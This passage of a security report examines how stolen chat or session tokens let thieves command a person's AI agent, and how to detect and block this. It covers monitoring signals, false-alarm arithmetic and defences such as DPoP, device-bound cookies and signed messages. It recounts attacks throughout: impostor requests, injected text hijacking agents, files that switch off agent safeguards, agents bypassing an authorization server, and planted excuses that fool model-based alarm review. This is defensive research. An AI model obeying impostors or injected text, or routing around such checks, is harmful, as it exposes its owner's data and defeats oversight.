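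The impostors should vary in how much they know. One group could write without reading the old messages, another could study them first, and a third could use a language model to imitate the owner's style. Their requests should range from routine ones, such as the invoice summary, to ones the owner has never made, such as forwarding all her invoices to a new address. The owner should also make some unusual requests, because otherwise the agent could score well by objecting to anything new.

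In some trials, the owner and the impostor should send the same request, word for word, after the same conversation. The agent should respond to both at the same rate. If it doesn't, some other information is revealing the impostor, such as the time of day or a device name that the software passes to the model, and the researchers would need to account for it.

The main result would be how often the agent obeys, asks for confirmation or refuses, reported separately for the owner and the impostor. Even a small error rate for the owner matters. If she sends fifty requests a day and the agent wrongly challenges 1% of them, she will get a needless challenge about every two days and may soon start approving challenges without reading them.

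## Signals that separate a thief's requests from the owner's

The model receives little more than the text of a request, but other parties can see how the request arrived and what the agent did in response. These signals fall into four groups: the connection, the use of the token, the sender's behaviour and the agent's activity.

### Who can see each signal

| Signal | Chat platform | Gateway | AI provider | Employer |
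|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection (address, device, client software) | Yes | Only for programs that connect to it directly | Only if the owner uses the provider's own site or app | Through the platform's audit log, if its plan includes one |
| Token use (one session in two places) | For its own sessions | For its own tokens and paired devices | For its own sessions | Through the same audit log |
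| Behaviour (hour, pace, writing style, order of requests) | For chat messages | Yes | For text that reaches its model | If it keeps the messages |
| Agent activity (tools, searches, new schedules) | Only what the agent posts in the chat | Yes | The tool calls its model writes | Through logs from the gateway and connected services |

In the invoice example, Slack can detect that the owner's session has become active on an unfamiliar laptop in another country. The gateway can't, because Slack sends it little more than her account's identifier and the message text. Even if the owner had told her agent to be suspicious of requests from abroad, the agent couldn't recognise one.

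Slack records the missing details in an audit log, whose entries can include the user's network address, client software and session ID. But Slack provides these logs only to customers on Enterprise Grid, its plan for large organisations, and they go to administrators, not to the agent. According to Sumo Logic, a company that sells log analysis, only active steps produce entries, so a thief who just reads messages may leave none. An employer can match Slack's log to the gateway's log by account and time, though probably not before the agent answers. Someone who runs an agent at home usually has no audit log.

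Microsoft's logs are easier to connect. Its sign-in log records a session ID and a unique identifier for each token, and Microsoft includes such identifiers in its logs for mail, Teams, shared files and its data interface. An investigator who finds a suspicious session can trace what it did in each service. But these identifiers would not link the session to mail that an agent read with its own token.

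### Address, device and client software

The best-known connection signal is impossible travel, activity from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Microsoft's related check, atypical travel, also considers where the person usually signs in. It learns a new user's habits over 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, and ignores places that colleagues regularly use. Another check looks for unfamiliar devices, browsers and networks, but stays off for at least a new user's first five days.

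Slack's *Anomalous events* lists similar checks. Slack flags a token used from a new network, a cloud hosting company or Tor, a service that hides a user's IP address. It also flags unexpected changes in client software, such as a switch to an older version.

These checks work well against a thief who uses a stolen token on his own computer and doesn't try to hide it, but less well against anyone more careful. *XSS-FP* (2012), a paper on identifying browsers, rejected network addresses as a test for stolen sessions because a person's address can change as they move around and many users can share one address. It also warned against trusting the user agent, the text in which a browser describes itself, because an attacker can change it.

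Criminals later sold ways around such checks. Genesis Market, an online shop for stolen sessions that opened in late 2017, let customers bypass fingerprinting controls, which recognise a device by its technical details. According to Oort, an identity security company, the market was offering data from more than 450,000 infected computers shortly before police closed it in 2023.

The owner's requests can also look suspicious. Her phone changes networks when she leaves home, and a VPN can make her appear to be abroad. If she runs her agent on a rented server and lets it act in Slack with her user token, Slack may flag the server's cloud address.

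### One session in two places

A service may be able to detect a stolen session token because the thief and the owner hold separate copies. Slack's *Catching Compromised Cookies* explains how Slack looks for this. Slack regularly renews a user's session cookie, records the renewal time in both the cookie and its own database, and compares the two times on later requests.

Suppose malware copies the owner's cookie on Monday and Slack renews hers on Tuesday. If the thief tries his copy on Wednesday, it still carries the time it had on Monday, which no longer matches the database. If he uses his copy before Slack renews hers, Slack may renew his instead, and then hers won't match when she next opens Slack. In either case, Slack can tell that two copies exist, but it can't tell from the times which one is the thief's.

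Early versions raised many false alarms. For example, if a laptop went to sleep before the new cookie arrived, it later presented the old one, as a thief would. Slack removed many of these alarms by ignoring a mismatch when the request came from the network address stored with the old time. It also began updating the database only after it had proof that the user's device had saved the new cookie. Restoring a computer from a backup can still set off the alarm. Slack gives no error rates. It combines each mismatch with other information about the device and network, and logs only the mismatches it rates as high risk.

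One early alarm correctly detected a copied cookie, but the copying was harmless because a Slack employee had copied their own cookie to automate some tasks. An owner who gave her agent her Slack cookie would look the same.

Dermott, Robson and Haag (2023), from Okta and the log-analysis company Splunk, wrote a search for device tokens that appear with more than one network address and more than one browser or operating system. Requiring both changes avoids flagging people who only change networks, such as by taking a laptop to a café. Microsoft's check for anomalous tokens looks for unusual lifetimes and unfamiliar locations in session and refresh tokens. Microsoft says the check is more likely than normal to raise false alarms at its low and medium risk levels.

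A service can also detect a stolen refresh token if it issues a new one at each use and cancels the old one. Once the thief and the owner's app both have a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token. A bot token usually stays the same between uses, so this method can't detect a stolen copy.

None of these checks detects a thief who controls the owner's browser through malware, because he doesn't need a second copy of the cookie.

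### Token replay by Storm-2755

Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* shows what token replay looked like in a real campaign. Storm-2755 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that tried to divert the salaries of employees in Canada. The group captured victims' passwords and session tokens through a fake sign-in page that appeared in search results for terms such as "Office 365".

The clearest sign was a change of client software in the sign-in logs. After a particular sign-in error, the session continued under the same ID, but its client became Axios, a programming library for sending web requests. An employee's session wouldn't normally switch from a browser to Axios. Automatic sign-ins then followed about every 30 minutes until someone revoked the tokens.

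The thieves also behaved unusually. They renewed sessions at around 5 a.m. in the victim's time zone, when the real user was unlikely to sign in again and invalidate the stolen session. They searched company sites for words such as "payroll", "finance" and "admin". They also created mail rules that hid any message containing "direct deposit" or "bank", so victims didn't see HR's replies. At least one employee's pay went to the thieves.

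Storm-2755 was easy to spot partly because it left the name Axios in the logs. A group that imitated the victim's browser would have removed the most obvious clue. Microsoft's account covers only the intrusions Microsoft found and doesn't include how many legitimate sessions show some of the same signs.

If Storm-2755 had sent commands to a victim's agent through Slack, the agent's gateway would not have received the session ID or any sign of Axios. It could have detected a request at 5 a.m., or a search for payroll documents followed by a new mail rule, but only if the thieves had used the agent for those steps.

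### Hour, pace and writing style

The gateway receives the text and time of every message, so it can compare them with the owner's habits without the platform's help. A request in the middle of the owner's night is slightly suspicious, but she may be travelling or unable to sleep. The rate of requests helps detect a thief who uses a script. Slack, for example, flags users who make more requests than its own apps normally would. But a thief who types three questions to an agent sends requests no faster than the owner, even if the agent then searches a thousand emails for him.

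Writing style is another possible signal. In authorship verification, a program decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Researchers often measure the program's performance by its equal error rate, which is the share of impostors it accepts when it is set to reject the same share of genuine authors.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *AuthBench*, tested 50 methods on a collection of 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. The lowest equal error rate was 10.4% for texts of up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), 7.8% for 11–100 tokens and 4.8% for more than 500. "Summarise this week's invoices" would fall in the shortest group. Error rates would probably be higher for a stolen session, because many of the comparisons were between texts in different languages or on different subjects, while a thief would write to the agent in the owner's language, often about her work.

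Actual prompts are harder to tell apart. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20,680 prompts that 1,034 people had sent to ChatGPT. Half were shorter than about 98 characters. The best method, which compared word choice, had an equal error rate of 38%, meaning it would reject 38% of the owner's prompts and accept 38% of a stranger's. An owner who sends fifty requests a day would get about 19 needless challenges. When set to accept only 1% of strangers' prompts, the system recognised 17% of genuine ones.

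The paper nevertheless calls prompts a viable way to identify people, partly because another of its methods picked the right author from several hundred known users 64% of the time. That result assumes the writer is one of the known users, which a thief usually isn't.

The test was harder than an agent's task in two ways. The researchers identified users by network address, so some "users" may have been several people. They also compared each impostor with every known user and kept the closest match, while a thief has to resemble one particular owner. An agent with months of the owner's messages might therefore do better than 38%.

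But the thief can read those messages too, and could easily try having a language model imitate the owner. Patel and colleagues didn't test this. They did test rewording the prompts with a language model, which raised the error rate of their combined system from 42% to 70%. An owner who has an AI tidy up her messages could therefore look like a stranger.

Longer writing samples make it easier to tell authors apart. *GerAV* (2026), a study of German texts, found that models were about nine percentage points more accurate when they compared collections of messages instead of single ones. An agent could judge the last twenty messages together, but a thief who needs only one request would be done long before sending twenty.

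### What the agent does

The gateway can also check whether the agent is doing something new, such as using a tool for the first time, opening folders the owner has never mentioned or searching everywhere for passwords. Actions that would give a thief lasting access are more serious, such as adding a permitted sender, scheduling a job or turning off approval prompts. Most owners do these things rarely, so a gateway could report each one without sending many alerts, and it should send them somewhere other than the chat the order came from. Heavy use is another sign for a session at an AI provider, though it revealed the Claude thefts only because the thief used so much.

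Some researchers look for unusual sequences of tool calls. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a system that learns the normal order of an agent's steps and the conditions for each step. They tested it on an agent that directs patients to clinic departments and one that files purchase requests. For each agent, they produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, in which the steps came in the wrong order or didn't fit together. For example, the clinic agent might send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

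With the best model for each agent, the system caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs, and about 97% of its clinic alarms were correct. For purchasing runs, the figures were 93% and about 94%. The published accuracy figures imply that the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, so the system wrongly flagged roughly 3% of normal clinic runs and 6% of normal purchasing runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted attacks.

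Both test agents follow a fixed routine. A personal agent might book a flight in the morning and repair a website in the afternoon, which leaves much less of a pattern to learn. A thief who asks for the week's invoices also sets off the same steps as the owner would. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which looks for unapproved agents on office computers, makes the general point that authorisation depends on identity and policy, not on behaviour. In one of its tests, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script in the same way, so no detector based only on behaviour could have told them apart.

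#### Does an assistant hide a thief's searches?

Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that a thief leaves a smaller trace by using Microsoft 365 Copilot to search for files. A thief who looks through folders by hand creates a record each time he opens a file. If he asks Copilot for "the most recent financial reports" instead, Varonis says, he leaves a few Copilot queries rather than dozens of file records, and older monitoring rules may miss those queries.

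Varonis sells monitoring for Microsoft 365 and gives no measurements to support the claim. The mechanism is plausible, however, and Vectra AI's *Suspicious Copilot for M365 Access* says that Copilot doesn't always log the files it used for an answer. Vectra also sells detection software, so it has the same commercial interest. A convincing test would have people find the same documents both ways and compare the logs.

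If the employer keeps the text of prompts, a single prompt such as "find documents containing customer payment information" reveals more about a thief's intentions than a list of opened files. The amount of activity recorded also depends on the product. OpenClaw's gateway logs the agent's tool calls, so a search there could leave a detailed trace.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. In a hypothetical company, agents receive 100,000 requests a day, 10 of them from a thief. A detector that catches 95% of the thief's requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch nine or ten of the thief's requests.

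- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

The security team would have to check about 106 alarms for each real one. TraceAegis would have the same problem. If it performed as well here as it did on the clinic agent, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct, down from 97%.

Now suppose the company adds a second, independent signal of the same quality and raises an alarm only when both agree.

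- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9 a day
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 19 ≈ 47%

The company now misses about one of the thief's ten requests each day, but its staff can check 19 alarms.

Real thefts may be rarer than this. Weinert's *New developments in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* gives a 2023 figure of 11 detections of token replay per 100,000 active users a month. At that rate, a company with 2,000 users would have one detection about every four and a half months. The figure leaves out thefts that Microsoft missed and may include false alarms.

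#### When two signals have the same cause

The 47% figure holds only if the two signals make unrelated mistakes. An owner who takes a new laptop on a business trip changes both her address and her device. If the second signal also flags half of the honest requests that the first flagged, the company gets 500 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

Slack recommends looking for several anomalies together, such as unusual client software, heavy downloading and a suspicious session cookie. But in its own example, a salesman who is about to leave the company sets off three alarms on his own account by copying files with a single scraping program.

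The failure is worse when a thief sends his requests through malware on the owner's computer. They then come from her address, device and client software, so a connection signal flags them only as often as it flags hers, about 1% of the time. Two such signals would both flag one of his requests about once every 1,000 days. A behaviour signal that still caught 95% of his requests would find 9.5 a day alone, but requiring a connection signal to fire too would cut that to about one every ten days. The company could instead raise an alarm when either signal fires, but it would then have about 2,000 false alarms a day.

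#### Adding signals up

A security team can give each signal a weight and add up the weights, instead of requiring particular signals to agree. Canale tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), using a simulated company with 200 employees and 415,040 logged events a day. The simulated attacks included stolen sessions, misuse by insiders and malicious programs.

Each person or device has a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. A new signal with weight *w* changes it to

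r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals that each have a weight of 0.5 give a score of 0.75, enough to pass the alert threshold of 0.7. The formula treats signals as independent evidence, so two signals with the same cause can raise the score too much. Canale also reduces the weight of rules that fire often. In the version he recommends, a rule that fires ten times a day counts half as much as one that almost never fires.

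| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found if analysts allow 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Unusual behaviour alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Weighted signals for each person or device | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules and behaviour, weighted and shared between linked people and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The last method counts part of a device's risk toward its owner's risk. This helps most when an attack leaves evidence in several systems, as would a command that travels from Slack through a gateway to a mail service. An employer could use this method only if it had the logs from all those systems and knew which accounts and devices belonged together.

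Scores also have to fade, or every employee would eventually look suspicious. Canale halves them every six hours, so after a day only a sixteenth of a signal's effect remains. A thief who waits a day between steps could therefore stay below the threshold. Remembering signals for longer increases false alarms, which rose from about 10 a day to 120 when Canale lengthened the halving time from one hour to 24.

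These results are close to a best case. The simulated company logs nearly everything and faces about 36 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would expect. The best method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on types of attack that Canale added after tuning the rules. His systems detected a test team's activity in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

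Canale also had language models review the alarms. The models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. Attackers could make this worse by writing plausible excuses into fields they controlled, such as a claim that an engineer had authorised a repair. The models did much better when fixed rules sent the riskiest alarms straight to people and let the models dismiss others only when they were confident.

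False alarms are especially harmful when they interrupt an owner's work. Slack can automatically end a user's sessions after any of seven kinds of anomaly, but by default it does so only for access through Tor and data scraping. An administrator has to turn on the response to stale or unexpected cookies, the sign most closely tied to a copied session.

### Planted decoys

A decoy is a fake credential or file that no legitimate request should use. Patten (2025) proposed planting fake session cookies to detect theft and misuse. An infostealer that copies every cookie in a browser would take the fake one too, and any attempt to use it would raise an alarm. False alarms would be rare because the owner never needs the fake cookie. But the decoy works only if the thief tries it, and someone who picks only Claude sessions out of the stolen data would ignore a decoy for another site.

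An owner can also put decoys where her agent can find them, such as a false password in its memory or a file called "payroll logins". The gateway could raise an alarm when the agent opens the file, but an honest request to find everything about payroll would also trigger it. An alarm that goes off only when someone tries the password would be more reliable, though an agent looking for a way to finish a task might try the password itself. If the owner tells the agent to leave the decoys alone, a thief could ask it which files are decoys.

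Using a different false password in each place also helps the owner trace a leak. If someone tries the one from the agent's memory and not the one from an old Slack message, the owner knows to start by checking the agent's memory.

Decoys can catch thieves who search for secrets. Storm-2755 searched for "payroll" and "admin" and might have found one, and the attacker who asked METR's agent for its API key might have received a false key alongside the real one. A thief who asks only for this week's invoices would never come across a decoy, so an owner can't assume her session is safe just because no one has triggered one.

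## Designs that make a stolen token harder to use

Detection starts only once a thief is using a credential. Developers can also design credentials so that a copy fails on another computer, or limit what an agent will do for anyone who presents a valid credential.

### Tokens tied to a private key

A bearer token works for a thief because the server checks only the token. With proof of possession, the server also checks that the sender holds a private key. The owner's software creates a pair of keys, gives the server the public one and signs with the private one. Signing doesn't reveal the private key, so a thief can't use a token found in a log file.

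#### DPoP

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard way to do this for OAuth tokens, the kind an agent uses to reach a mail service. An agent that reads its owner's invoices would use it like this:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and asks the mail provider for an access token. It attaches a proof, a short statement signed with the private key.
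2. The provider checks the proof and issues a token that works only with that key.
3. The software signs a new proof for every request it sends to the mail service.
4. The mail service compares the proof with the token and the request before it answers.

Each proof covers the type of request (such as reading or submitting data), the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The server can also supply a nonce for the software to include.

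The standard lists twelve checks for the server. Several only confirm that the proof has the right format, and the rest block the obvious ways to use a copied token. A thief who sends only the token fails because he has no proof. If he signs a proof with his own key pair, the signature is valid, but his public key isn't the one tied to the token. A proof captured from the agent works only for the same type of request to the same address, and only until the server considers it too old. A server that stores the identifiers of earlier proofs can also reject reused ones within that time.

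The proof doesn't cover the content of a request. A thief with a fresh proof for sending mail might attach it to a different message if the server didn't store identifiers. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS, the encryption that web connections already use, to protect the content.

They also exclude malicious code that runs in a web page and can use the key. Such code can sign proofs without copying the key. It can also sign proofs with future dates, which the thief can use later on his own computer unless the server requires a nonce that he can't predict.

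DPoP might have stopped the Drift thief from replaying stolen tokens at Salesforce, but only if Salesloft had kept the private keys somewhere the thief couldn't copy them. The thief was inside Salesloft's systems, where a key in an ordinary file would have been as easy to take as a token.

The standard also assumes ordinary web requests. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for other connections, including those that use the Model Context Protocol. It is an early draft by one engineer at eBay.

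#### Mutual TLS

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, ties the token to a certificate, a file that contains a public key. When the agent's software opens a connection, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The mail provider can put a hash of the certificate in the token. The mail service later compares that hash with the hash of the certificate used on the connection that delivered the token, and must refuse the request if they differ. A thief who opens his own connection without the private key can't use the token.

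With mutual TLS, the software proves possession of its private key once per connection, so it doesn't have to sign each request. But the connection opens before the token arrives, so the service has to know in advance to ask for a certificate. Fett and colleagues add that certificates are awkward for people using browsers. Mutual TLS therefore suits a program calling a mail service better than a person opening a chat page.

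If software that has registered for these tokens connects without a certificate, the standard lets the provider either return an error or issue an ordinary token, which lacks this protection. An administrator should make sure that the provider returns an error.

Many agents don't use tokens that either standard could protect. According to a figure cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

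#### Sessions tied to a computer

A person who logs in to a chat page usually gets a cookie rather than an OAuth token. Device Bound Session Credentials, a feature of Google's Chrome browser, ties the login session to her computer. The draft standard, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), adds a few steps to an ordinary session:

1. After login, the site asks the browser to register the session. The browser creates a key pair and sends the site the public key.
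2. The site issues a short-lived cookie, which the browser sends with each request as usual.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back the next request and uses the private key to sign a challenge from the site.
4. The site checks the signature and issues a new cookie.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that Chrome keeps the private key needed to renew a cookie in a security chip, from which it can't be exported. An infostealer can therefore copy the cookie but can't renew it.

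A copied cookie still works until it expires. If a site renewed its cookies every ten minutes, a thief could use a copied one for up to ten minutes. That is long enough to ask an agent on its chat page for this week's invoices or to set up a scheduled job that keeps running after the cookie expires.

Malware on the owner's computer can also keep using the session, because any program running under her account can probably use the chip to sign. W3C argues that this at least forces the malware to act locally, where it is easier to detect. If malware is already present when she logs in, it can register its own key and copy it to another computer.

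Company logins create another opening. Many employees reach Slack through an identity provider, which often doesn't ask for a password again if they are already logged in. Malware could use that existing login to start a new Slack session with its own key. The draft would address this by making both sites use the key from the original login, and Ackerman and colleagues list this among the features they are still developing.

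Chrome 146 brought Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to Windows in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that it was on by default for users of Workspace, Google's office software. *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported its extension to Macs in August.

Each website also has to add support. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) describes how Report URI, a web security service, offered the feature to 1% of logins in July and to all of them from 1 September. By late September, 67.7% of its active sessions had a key. The service's users are mostly developers and security staff, so other sites may get a different share. Helme believes that Report URI was one of the first sites outside Google to do this,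 which suggests that most owners still reach their agents with ordinary cookies. *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026) describes an experimental version in .NET 11, Microsoft's kit for building web applications, so support may become easier to add.

There is little evidence that the feature reduces theft. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions at Google, but give no figure and don't explain how they measured it. Helme's 67.7% measures coverage, not theft. A site could test the feature by enabling it for a random share of logins and comparing thefts with the rest, though a small site might have too few thefts to learn much.

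ThaiCERT's *JSCeal Malware Can Bypass Google Authentication Using Stolen Session Cookies* (2026) warned in September that thieves were still entering Google accounts with cookies from Chrome and similar browsers. It doesn't specify whether any of those sessions had a key, so it isn't evidence that thieves have defeated the feature.

The protection can also fail without a site's developers noticing. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* lists faults that came up in production, two of which turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. Developers should therefore test from time to time that an expired cookie stops working on another computer.

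### A signature on every message

The designs above protect a connection or a login. Kodathala, whose tests showed how unevenly models refuse attacks, proposes checking every message the owner sends. The system, aiAuthZ, is a server, separate from a gateway like OpenClaw's, that sits between the agent and its tools.

Each user has a secret key. When the owner writes "summarise this week's invoices", a program on her side computes

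signature = HMAC-SHA256(her key, user ID + session ID + SHA-256 hash of the message + nonce + time)

The server checks that the timestamp is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the signature matches, and that the nonce is new. A thief who captures the message can't send it again, because the server has already seen the nonce. The thief can't change "summarise" to "forward" either, because the hash of the message would change and the signature would no longer match.

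The server then records the message as the session's active message for a limited time. Every tool call must include that message's identifier. If the agent tries to search her mail the next day without a new message from her, the server refuses. It also ties each session to the first person who sends a valid message in it and rejects anyone else.

A signature shows who sent a request but not whether that person is allowed to make it, so the server checks each request against a policy. The policy lists which roles may use each tool, limits how often they may use it, and restricts details such as file locations, web addresses and recipients. The server keeps the policy on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so injected text that takes control of the agent can't rewrite it.

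#### What the tests found

With aiAuthZ in place, none of the attacks reached a tool on any of the 15 models. This mostly follows from the set-up, because the experiment always gave the attacker the role of a non-owner and the policy allowed only owners to use the tools that the attacks needed. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the useful result is that the protection doesn't depend on which model the owner chooses.

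In a second test, which shows more about the value of knowing who is asking, Kodathala rebuilt the logic of two other systems and compared all three on nine of the case studies from *Agents of Chaos*.

| Design | What it checks | Cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | The sender, the tool and the details of the call | 9 of 9 |
| In the style of the Open Agent Passport | The tool and the details of the call | 4 of 9 |
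| In the style of the Agent Identity Protocol | The chain of permission from one agent to another | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases where the first two designs gave different results, an impostor asked for a tool that the owner also needs, such as a shell. A policy that doesn't distinguish between requesters has to allow the tool for both of them or for neither. The Agent Identity Protocol's zero is less informative, because its designers expect people to combine it with a separate policy. The tests also used Kodathala's own reconstructions of the designs, so the table compares the underlying ideas rather than actual products.

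aiAuthZ's policy decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a call to the model took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Kodathala contrasts that decision time with a typical 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, but that system looks up its policy over the internet. An owner who runs aiAuthZ on a separate machine, as the design requires, would also wait for the network.

In a simulated bank, aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes. The signature did not help, because the injected instructions arrived during the user's own session. Much of the protection came from a list of approved payees. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to someone new, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 100% to 80%.

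#### What a stolen key would change

No attacker in these tests had the user's key, and Kodathala assumes that nobody discloses it. A thief with the key could sign a new message with a new nonce and the current time. All three checks would pass, and the thief would get the owner's role.

The design should work against a thief who has only the owner's Slack session, because the session doesn't contain the signing key. But the ordinary Slack app can't add such a signature, so the owner would need another program to sign her messages. She would then lose some of the convenience of giving orders from an app she already uses.

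The agent's software would also have to discard unsigned messages. Suppose the owner sends a signed request and the thief then writes an unsigned one in the same Slack conversation. If the software passes both to the model, the model may act on the thief's request, and the software could attach the identifier of the owner's message to the resulting tool call. The server would then treat the call as a valid one from the owner.

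An agent can also bypass the server. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those and never went through aiAuthZ. The strongest remedy is to keep the passwords and tokens for outside services on the aiAuthZ server, so that the built-in tools have no credentials to use. The server adds the credentials to a request only after approving it.

### Hardware keys for agents

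A passkey keeps its private key where a thief can't easily copy it, but a person must touch a sensor or enter a PIN each time. An agent that works overnight can't do that. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a passkey equivalent for agents.

A small program, separate from the agent, keeps a different key for each service in the computer's security chip. The owner uses her own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need her approval, and an expiry date. When the agent wants to read a code repository, the steps are:

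1. The repository service sends a challenge that works only once.
2. The program checks that the mandate covers the service and the action.
3. If the mandate requires approval, the program sends a description of the action to the owner's phone, and she approves it with her passkey.
4. The program signs the challenge, the service's address, the action and a counter that goes up each time.
5. The service checks all of these and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key through DPoP.

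The software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, not from the model. If injected text sends the agent to a fake copy of the site, the software has no key for that address.

Ganesan has not built the full system. The paper instead works out what would have happened in five real incidents.

| Incident | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text made an agent publish private GitHub code (2025) | Contained | The mandate would name the repositories the agent could use |
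| A crafted title made coding agents leak secrets (2026) | Blocked | The agents would have no secrets to leak |
| Files in code repositories switched off agents' safeguards (2025–2026) | Contained | The rules would be outside the agent |
| Malicious Nx packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines (2025) | Blocked | The keys would be in hardware, not in files |
| The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen tokens to publish copies of itself (2025–2026) | Blocked | Publishing would need a person's approval, and the keys would not work elsewhere |

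These are the designer's own judgements, and they assume that the services would have accepted the new keys and that the developers would have removed their old tokens. A developer who kept one old publishing token in a file would still have been exposed to the worm.

A thief who gave an agent orders through its owner's chat account could have it do anything in the mandate that didn't need approval, because the keys would work for his orders as they do for the owner's. The owner's protection would come from a narrow mandate and from the approvals on her phone. None of the five incidents involves a thief giving orders this way.

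### Limiting what a valid request can do

Limiting what an agent is allowed to do helps even when every identity check has failed. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose putting these limits in a capability token, a signed document that names one agent, one service, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The service can ask the agent to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a copied token isn't enough.

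An agent can pass on part of its authority but can't increase it. In one example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas gives a second agent a token for reserving flights worth up to $1,500. The airline can check the whole chain of authority back to the user and refuse a request above that limit. At this stage the agents can only hold seats and rooms. To pay for them, they need new tokens, which Atlas issues after the user has approved the plan.

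The short expiry dates matter because capability tokens can be hard to cancel. A service that checks a token without contacting anyone may still accept one the user has withdrawn. Checking with a central server each time solves this but makes every request slower. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually worth accepting. Their proposal includes a worked example but no test.

Limiting who an agent can send data to doesn't stop a thief with the owner's chat session from reading that data in the chat. Suppose the owner's agent may send invoices only to her accountant. The thief can't make the agent email him the invoices, but he can ask it for a summary in Slack and read the reply there. To prevent that, the owner would have to keep the agent from showing invoices in Slack at all.

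### Why the approval has to go somewhere else

An owner may occasionally want her agent to do something risky, such as sending invoices to a new address. She can allow it but require her approval each time. This protects her only if the thief can't give that approval.

If the agent asks for confirmation in the same chat, an attacker with a stolen token can give it. He writes "forward this week's invoices to this address", the agent replies "Are you sure?", and he types "yes". The answer comes from the same account as the request, so it provides no new information about who is using that account. Requiring a longer answer, or a code that the agent has just posted in the chat, doesn't help, because the attacker can read whatever the account's owner can.

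The approval has to depend on something that wasn't on her laptop, such as a passkey stored only on her phone. Sending the question to her phone through Slack isn't enough, because the thief's session shows the same conversation. A different chat app may not be enough either, because an infostealer on her laptop could have taken her Slack and Telegram sessions together.

An approval also has to apply to one particular action. If the user approves "send email", the thief might use the approval for his own message. In Ganesan's design, the user's passkey signs a hash of the exact request, so an approval for one recipient can't be used for another. OpenClaw also ties its approvals for shell commands to the exact request, but it describes them as guardrails for the operator's intentions, not as a barrier between hostile users. It also warns that they don't track every file a command might load.

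An approval protects nothing if the owner gives it without reading the prompt. Ganesan warns of approval fatigue, in which people accept prompts out of habit because they see so many. The paper limits prompts to actions listed in the mandate and leaves the question of whether people read them to future user studies. Researchers could test this by occasionally showing users a prompt for an action they never requested and counting how many approve it. They should vary the number of daily prompts between groups, since people probably pay more attention to rare prompts.

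The thief can also time his request for when the owner expects an approval prompt, such as just after she has asked her agent to email some invoices. She is more likely to notice that the request isn't hers if the prompt shows the recipient's full address and the number of files, and not just "send invoices". A prompt that arrives while she isn't using the agent is a useful warning, provided that she can report it as well as decline it.

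Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can approve enough requests this way to keep up with autonomous agents. They are probably right if every tool call needs approval. But an owner who approves only new payees, new recipients and new scheduled jobs might see a few prompts a week. Even then, owners can loosen the rule for convenience, as LiteLLM did with its rule on approving releases.

### Does every message need a signature?

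OpenClaw and Kodathala disagree about whether a login should be enough to authorize later commands. OpenClaw's guide to reporting security flaws lists "Needs per-message signatures on every frame to be secure" as a common misreading (a frame is one unit of data on a connection). OpenClaw holds that the gateway only needs to check who is connecting. Kodathala holds that authority should come from the latest verified message rather than a long-lived session.

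OpenClaw assumes that a gateway's users trust each other, while Kodathala discusses agents that also receive messages from strangers, where the software around the model may misidentify the sender. OpenClaw's entry also concerns direct connections to the gateway, which a command sent through Slack doesn't use.

Three thieves show how much the signature adds.

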